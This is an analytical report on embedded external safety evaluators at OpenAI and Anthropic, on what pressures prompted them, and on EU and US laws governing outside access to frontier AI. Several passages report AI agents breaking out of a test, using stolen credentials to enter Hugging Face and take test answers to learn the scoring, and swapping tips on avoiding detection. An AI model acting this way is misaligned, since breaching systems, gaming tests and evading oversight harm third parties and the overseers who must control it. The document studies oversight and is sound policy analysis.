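Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can examine relevant code, data and training records and query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

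Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information from them, including evidence for their conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them available only inside OpenAI, along with raw reasoning text, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI will not pay Transluce,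 but will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious limitation, because the public has no other way to examine those models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements about access to that committee.

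METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, using the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

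Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. It also plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hardly an independent check on the company.

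The table compares the better-documented arrangements with the Forum's conditions.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | Contact with staff | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's minimum | Several organisations at each company | Whatever senior employees doing comparable risk work can | Candid one-on-one conversations | Time-limited redactions for critical interests |
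| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, for three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | A broad public summary, with redactions they couldn't independently disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and architecture | Staff may treat them much like colleagues | Redactions in fixed categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
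| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, for four months | Agreed models, checkpoints, code and training records | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions, and confirmation by OpenAI of most of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

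Even Anthropic's terms don't quite meet the Forum's minimum, which makes no exception for architecture. But Anthropic lets METR see everything except the items it lists as off limits, while OpenAI's assessors may see only what OpenAI lists. Anthropic's approach is much better for an evaluator who doesn't yet know where the problem is.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they would see what employees tell each other rather than what they tell an assessor.

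The rules on staff contact also make it difficult for employees to volunteer information. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a safety test is misleading therefore can't tell Apollo why without OpenAI knowing, and few would want to do that so soon after the October dismissals.

One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak has an obvious grievance, but Transluce's description supports him on the extent of the access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short. He noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of 29 September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The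 accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge, because it calls for independent evaluation without saying how evaluators should carry it out.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and that it had a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

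OpenAI had several examples to work from, although the industry has not agreed on a standard. The Forum's letter was two months old, METR had published its own proposals, and Anthropic's terms had been public for a month. The lack of a standard might explain why OpenAI started cautiously, but not why Altman promised more than the company then granted.

Transluce and OpenAI say they intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If the 2027 agreements still restrict assessors to approved employees and selected records, it will be hard to defend the current limits as a first step towards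 deeper access.

### Why did the companies restrict access?

The restrictions mostly fit the companies' stated fear of leaks to rivals. Anthropic shows METR almost everything but withholds architecture. The proposal to have employees watch evaluators and the ban on working for two companies at once would both make it harder to pass on secrets. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods, which presumably make assessors wait before taking certain other jobs. These conditions would do little to keep out campaigners, since someone who wants a pause but has no connection to a competitor could accept them all. A company worried about campaigning would be more likely to restrict evaluators' public statements.

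If OpenAI can already redact secrets from Apollo's reports, it doesn't need a separate rule about employees' remarks to prevent leaks. The rule could also keep Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake and reduce OpenAI's legal risk. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A careless remark by an employee, published in an independent report, could help the state's lawyers.

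Anthropic also seems to have demanded more editorial control than it needed to protect its secrets. By 15 October it had accepted narrow redactions for METR, although its secrets were no less valuable than they had been ten days earlier. It may have made the original demand to protect its reputation, or the demand may just have been its lawyers' opening position.

Confidentiality terms can ease a company's fear that campaigners will leak information, but not its resentment of their campaigning. In 2026 both companies gave evaluators deeper access in return for limits on what the evaluators could reveal, though the companies might trust a known campaigner less to keep to such limits. The evidence about motives is one-sided because it comes from the companies and from people close to the negotiations, and a company is unlikely to volunteer that it excludes people for their opinions.

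### Could an embedded evaluator campaign for a slowdown?

The published terms do not forbid evaluators from campaigning for an AI slowdown. The terms Transluce lists cover access, payment, staff selection, disputes and publication. The published restrictions on METR and Apollo concern what they can see and what they can reveal about it. An evaluator could argue for a pause using public information without breaking the agreement, but could not use confidential findings in a speech. OpenAI also signed agreements with Apollo and METR after Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn testified to the Senate and METR's Beth Barnes spoke about going more slowly.

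This offers evaluators only limited reassurance, because the organisations have described their agreements in public without publishing the contracts. Transluce says its agreement "includes" the terms it lists, so there may be others. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which asked departing employees not to criticise the company, show that a restriction on speech can be in use before the public hears of it.

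OpenAI could also exclude campaigners when it approves an evaluator's staff. It may screen Transluce's people for security or confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest usually means something like owning shares in a competitor, but a suspicious manager could count membership of a campaign group as one. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines, but the promise doesn't mention people OpenAI turns away.

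Even the Forum's letter would offer a campaigner little protection. It asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators over their methods, discoveries or conclusions, but it doesn't mention their opinions on policy. If the head of an evaluator joined a campaign to stop a company's next training run, the company could let a six-week or four-month agreement expire and still meet all five conditions.

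### Who is still outside?

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 people in total. Other teams would add somewhat to that number, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of researchers who have passed through MATS. Neither company has named a university as an evaluator. Stephen Casper, who argued in 2024 that serious audits need more than black-box access, signed the Forum's letter as an assistant professor at Harvard, along with many other academics. These academics can read what the embedded teams publish, after redactions, but can't check the underlying records.

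The companies have practical reasons to admit so few people. Each visitor needs a desk, a secure computer and employees' time, and could leak information. The companies also prefer organisations they already know. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo had run joint studies with OpenAI. A newcomer to Anthropic's scheme starts with a narrow task and needs permission to publish, which makes it harder to build a reputation for independence. So the absence of small groups doesn't by itself suggest that the companies are punishing anyone.

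An organisation can sometimes gain access by working with a better-connected one. Redwood Research is not among the evaluators the two companies named in the autumn, but it worked inside OpenAI with METR during the summer. The 2026 agreements change very little for researchers without such a partner. They don't cover research credits, fellowships or ordinary collaborations. The Forum's signatories asked for broader access for independent researchers alongside embedding, and Transluce says it supports such efforts. Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face could add another organisation to the list, but they wouldn't give access to researchers who work alone.

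## Was it outside pressure that opened the companies?

Outside pressure probably helped to open Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but most of it didn't come from slowdown campaigners. AI agents at both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, and the companies then faced alarmed employees, reporters, senators and state officials. Campaign groups had been asking for a pause for more than three years by then, and neither company has credited them with its decision. The groups may still have had some influence, since executives have little reason to admit giving in to protesters.

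### From the attack to the lawsuit

During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI lost control of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger, unreleased model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the test answers. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI never had the option of keeping it secret.

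On 28 July employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that Jasmine Wang signed. The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The named signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

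More incidents came to light over the following weeks. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips on avoiding detection. OpenAI had kept quiet about it, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and in September it disclosed another break-in. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In the same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his public warning.

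Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called it "a great idea" the same day and wrote "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

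Four days later OpenAI published new rules for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. On 30 September, the day of the Senate hearing on rogue agents, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry. Axios reported that the agency's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

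California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring safe development and testing.

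### How much of this was slowdown advocacy?

Very little of the outside pressure on OpenAI came from campaigning for an AI slowdown. Hugging Face was the victim of a crime, reporters wanted a story, and Bonta was enforcing consumer-protection law. All of them could put pressure on OpenAI without wanting AI development to slow down.

The employee letter comes closest, since its signers asked for the means to set a deliberate pace. But it is an odd example of pressure on the companies, because the request went to Washington and some of the signers run the companies. According to Nolan's report on the letter, a company might like this request because it would fall behind its rivals if it slowed down alone, while a government-backed scheme could hold them all to the same rules and check that they complied.

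So the letter is good evidence that companies can welcome slowdown advocacy, at least when insiders lead it and the proposed limits would bind competitors too, but it doesn't show that confrontation works. Nobody can infer from Amodei's signature how he would treat a researcher who lobbied to stop Anthropic's next training run. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that some employees were uneasy about publicly signing even a letter their bosses supported, though a few may just have wanted to avoid reporters.

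Pressure from the campaign groups themselves doesn't fit the timing well. The Future of Life Institute's assembly in Washington was in mid-September, too late to have prompted the pledges. The institute's 2023 pause letter came more than three years before them, and Amodei says he thinks it was premature. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei reasons that models in 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

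No one can know enough to say, as a columnist in Deseret News (2026) did in August, that none of the earlier calls for brakes had made "the slightest difference". A campaign that has run at a similar volume since 2023 can't by itself explain a sudden change in September 2026, but it may have affected how people understood the attack when it came. After years of warnings about losing control of AI, reporters and senators had a ready interpretation for what might otherwise have passed as an ordinary data breach. Testing this would require asking the officials and journalists where they first met the idea, and it appears that no one has published an attempt to do so.

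### The attack and the officials

The Hugging Face attack is the event most likely to have prompted the companies to open up. OpenAI let METR and Redwood read its internal records because of it, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace, the other being that AI systems had begun helping to build their successors. The attack also strengthened an argument that evaluators had been making for some time, because the problem they worried about had been plausible but hypothetical before July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the usual test of a finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack, which arose much earlier in development.

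But Anthropic opened first and furthest, and if the attack were the whole explanation, OpenAI should have done so. Almost nine weeks also passed after the attack before any company promised employee-level access, which left plenty of time for other influences.

Government officials had strong influence throughout. In the two months before the employee letter, the Trump administration had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that had just lost weeks of sales had good reason to want a trusted outsider to vouch for them. Politics can also make some people trust evaluators less. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism.

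California's suit is a less likely cause, even though OpenAI announced its agreements on the same day. OpenAI had said on 9 October, more than five weeks earlier, that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The suit may have affected the date of the announcement, but it can't have produced the agreements. The investigation before the suit might have contributed to them, since OpenAI received the subpoena while its plans were still unsettled.

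Observers disagree about whether anybody forced OpenAI to act. ITPro says that political pressure did, and that OpenAI admits it. But ITPro bases this on OpenAI's remark that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which falls well short of an admission. Zvi Mowshowitz was glad about the agreements partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". He is right in the sense that no law required them and nobody can enforce the accord, but OpenAI may still have expected more trouble from senators, states and customers if it did nothing.

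Legal pressure may also make a company more secretive. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested this claim. If it's accurate, OpenAI gave less to officials who could sue it than to evaluators who had agreed to redactions, as most companies would on their lawyers' advice. In its reply to the suit, OpenAI said it had commissioned and published an independent report on the attack. Giving evaluators access was evidently useful to OpenAI in defending itself, so it has a reason to keep admitting them even if it dislikes some of their opinions.

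### Employees and rivals

Amodei believes that recruitment is a powerful way to change other companies. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He may overrate this strategy because it is his own. But his claim is plausible where a few thousand people have the skills that every company wants, and if true, it would mean that employees can put pressure on companies they don't work for.

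Staff dissent at Anthropic peaked just before the pledge. Coxon resigned days earlier, and several colleagues publicly agreed with him. His resignation can't have started Anthropic's opening, because the company had been giving METR internal data since mid-August and says the work began earlier in the year. But it might have persuaded Amodei to publish when he did, or to promise more. The resignation was itself partly a result of the attack, according to KJZZ.

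The clearest effect in the sequence is Anthropic's on OpenAI. Altman matched Amodei's pledge the day Amodei made it, and rivalry explains that timing much better than any investigation or protest does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Altman saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so he had presumably thought about the subject. But someone can agree that AI should go more slowly without having worked out what an evaluator may read. OpenAI's agreements came 65 days later and offered much less than employee-like access. We would expect this whether Altman promised first and asked his lawyers afterwards or had a serious plan that the lawyers cut down.

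If rivalry did lead OpenAI to open up, campaigners and evaluators don't need to move every company at once. They might do better to persuade the most receptive one and wait for its competitors to follow out of embarrassment. But a competitor can make a similar announcement without offering the same terms.

### Money and principle

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Investors might pay more for a company whose risks an outsider has checked, especially after a summer of break-ins. But they might pay less for one whose chief executive wants slower progress, because each new capability helps to justify the price. Neither company has said that the listing influenced its decision, though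 neither would be likely to say so even if it had.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator gives the commercial explanation some support. It named Faculty, which belongs to Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic would pay for the work. Anthropic was therefore not looking for its severest critic when it chose Faculty. But a month later it gave its deepest access to METR, which takes no money from AI companies and had already published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's monitoring software. Anthropic would probably have stopped at Faculty if it had been interested only in appearances.

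The companies' own safety aims also explain part of what happened, because both had started to open before the attack. They had shown METR their internal models early in the year. METR and Redwood's three-week visit to test OpenAI's monitoring began on 21 July, the day after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, so the three organisations had almost certainly arranged it beforehand. In June Anthropic had called for an agreement to pause or slow down. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that governments should have authority to intervene when AI systems pose significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

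In the September essay Amodei explained why Anthropic's own risk reports weren't enough, even at hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote. This is a good reason to embed evaluators, but it was just as good in 2025. Anthropic's principles can explain why it chose this remedy and went further than OpenAI, but not why it waited until September 2026. The attack and the alarm that followed are much more likely explanations for the timing. Amodei now says that Anthropic made the commitment "voluntarily and unilaterally", which is true in the same limited sense as Mowshowitz's remark about OpenAI.

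### Why didn't Google, Meta and xAI do the same?

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House accord, which included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The AI Evaluator Forum counted posts by Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the calls for embedding evaluators. But there seems to have been no announcement by early December that any of the three companies had embedded an evaluator.

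Google already gave outsiders some access. It had let METR use internal models in the spring, and in August it announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents these as a way to build trust in tests of proprietary models. Hassabis preferred to put the main check outside the company. In mid-July, before OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack, he proposed a standards body staffed by independent experts and funded by the leading AI companies. It would review new models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown. He had been working on the plan for months and said he was publishing it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). A company that expects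 such a body may see less need to host evaluators itself, and may also find it convenient to support a body that doesn't exist yet.

Meta also had an escaped-agent incident, and its chief scientist signed the employee letter. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Musk agreed with Amodei in three words but added that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Someone who thinks AI is controlled by deciding what to release has less use for evaluators who monitor training.

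Staff dissent didn't decide the outcome at Google either. Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* retells how Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from allowing the American military to use its models for almost any purpose. His complaint was about weapons rather than access, but his resignation shows that a frontier company can lose a researcher publicly and carry on as before.

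These comparisons favour explanations in which the chief executive's attitude matters. Meta had an incident and worried employees but didn't follow Anthropic, and the most obvious difference is that Zuckerberg disliked the whole subject. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had the most publicised break-ins, the coming share sales and the recent trouble with the government over releases. With only five companies, many traits will fit the pattern by chance. If 30 yes-or-no facts about them were each decided by a coin toss for each company, about one of the 30 would match the split between the two that opened and the three that didn't. The apparent link between opening and the coming share sales may be just such a coincidence.

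### An earlier case: Gemini 2.5 Pro

The events of 2026 happened too close together to isolate the effect of campaigners. The effect of PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind is easier to judge, because there was no comparable disaster and the group asked for specific things.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks and to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", without a safety report. It published a short model card on 16 April. On 28 April it published a longer document, in which it reported results from its tests for dangerous capabilities and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

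PauseAI held a protest with a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office at the end of June. In late August it published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on children's digital rights. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to say for each release which governments and independent groups had tested the model and when. PauseAI campaigns for a slowdown, but in this letter it demanded transparency and did not ask Google to stop or slow its work.

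Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that the testers were the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

PauseAI can't take credit for the April documents, which Google published before the protest and after complaints in the press. It has a better claim to credit for the names, which Google left out in April and later gave to a reporter who was writing about the letter. When Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, it met part of the third demand. Its announcement said that the institute had received early access and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. The campaign probably contributed to this. But Google might have made the change anyway, because it had agreed over the summer to follow the European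 Union's code of practice, which also encourages outside evaluation.

The campaign's gain was modest. Google disclosed information it already had, and nobody won the sort of access that METR later got at Anthropic. But there is no sign that outside researchers lost access because of the campaign. Apollo, which had no part in the protest, was still testing Google's models three months after the parliamentarians' letter. By then the government institute, which had received an earlier model after its release, had received a newer one before release.

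## Can law replace the companies' goodwill?

So far, law has replaced very little of the companies' goodwill. Governments have started to require outside checks on the largest AI companies, but the company usually picks the examiner, and the new AI laws don't give independent alignment researchers the right to study a frontier model.

Campaigners still have a good reason to want such laws. Google could stop naming its testers tomorrow, and Anthropic could ask METR's staff to leave. The first premise of the argument that campaigning reduces access is that companies grant access at their discretion. That would no longer be true if a statute required them to let outsiders in. Campaigners could even lose some access at first and be better off overall, if their pressure won a lasting legal right to it.

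A law that only requires companies to give some outsider access doesn't protect critics, though. If a company must hire an auditor but can choose any qualified one, it can pass over those who have called for a pause. So it matters who chooses the auditor, as well as what the auditor may see.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest right of access, but gives it to the European Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or by other means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse. Because the Commission picks the experts, it could appoint someone the company dislikes. But that person would be there to answer the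 Commission's questions about compliance or serious risks, and the Commission may decide not to appoint anyone.

The Code of Practice has more detailed terms, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter's obligations. They also said the AI Office, which enforces the rules, needed far more people, and supported a proposal to expand its safety unit to 100 staff.

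Companies that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for models comparable to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find evaluators after a reasonable search. The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, raw reasoning text and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. As written, this is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted in 2024, but the company still appoints the evaluators.

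Measure 3.5 of the Code, which covers models already on the market, comes closest to giving researchers a right of access. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models, including raw reasoning text and lightly safeguarded versions, and to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their tests or published findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A company can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days.

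This promise protects an evaluator's findings but not her campaigning. A company could still favour applicants who had never called for a pause, although published criteria would make this preference harder to hide. Companies can also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

### The American laws

Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It was the first to require an outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has "no analog in California or New York law". From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year.

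An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in detail from the signed law, sets out how the audit works. The company chooses and may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. It must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

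An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, mostly whether the company has written a safety plan, followed it and made the required disclosures. A company with a weak plan could pass. If a company refuses an audit, only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

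New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not give outside examiners access to AI companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the RAISE Act with California's earlier transparency law because both rely on companies to assess and disclose their own risks.

California's governor signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI models. The state must start certifying them by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. But the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework "voluntary", so companies needn't hire a verifier. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. It also forbids registered auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their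 own staff, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. The two laws make it easier to tell serious auditors from poor ones, which could help if a later law requires companies to hire auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

A federal bill would go much further. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would also require the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, and could therefore fault a weak plan that the company had followed perfectly.

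The bill would give verifiers access on request to records, systems and staff, as well as unredacted documents. A verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time, and would have to describe any important limits on its access. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the department to review it. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators in November 2026 offer much less.

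The company would still choose among the licensed verifiers, and it would have a strong motive to choose a lenient one. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development. To discourage leniency, the bill would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. That threat would work best if the department discovered the inadequate protection before something went badly wrong.

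Under the bill's subcontracting clause, a verifier could hand part of an assessment to a group with specialised expertise, bound by the same rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The bill gives the company no explicit veto over that choice, so a small independent alignment group that the company would never invite might gain access this way.

None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The original bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so Congress could have removed Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,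 2026) relays a Politico report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September already applies but imposes no legal duty. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Donald Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can sue a company that ignores it or dismisses its auditor.

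| Rule | Who gets in | What they can examine | Who chooses them | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts | The model, and source code if needed | The Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Models, raw reasoning text and some internals | The company | For companies that signed |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual auditor | Documents and controls | The company | From January 2028 |
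| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, unless a company invites them | Whatever the company agrees to | The company, with state-approved verifiers available | State certification by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Companies disclose their own assessments | Not applicable | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Auditors, and licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Records, systems and staff | The company | Not passed |
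| White House accord | An external auditor | Not specified | The company | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

### An audit is not an experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to find out when during training a model began to deceive its users. She needs a series of checkpoints, permission to run her own tests on them, and the freedom to publish what she finds. An Illinois auditor can do his job without any of these. He may ask whether the company carried out the deception tests in its safety plan, read the results, and interview the person responsible, all without using the model himself. His access to the company doesn't help her unless he hires her to work on the audit.

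Confidentiality also hinders researchers more than auditors. An auditor who sees everything and publishes little can still be useful, because a regulator or a board can act on his conclusions. Researchers need to describe their methods and show their data so that others can check and extend their work. The security rules that make companies willing to accept auditors would therefore make the same access nearly useless to many researchers.

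The Illinois bill does remove one small obstacle, but only for researchers whom a company already wants to help. Making a model available mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it under the bill, so the company needn't publish a transparency report first.

Researchers would need money as well as a legal right of access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Few university groups could pay that for one project. If a law required OpenAI to give researchers access to its systems but not to pay for the computing, most of these groups would still depend on the company's goodwill.

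### Safe harbors

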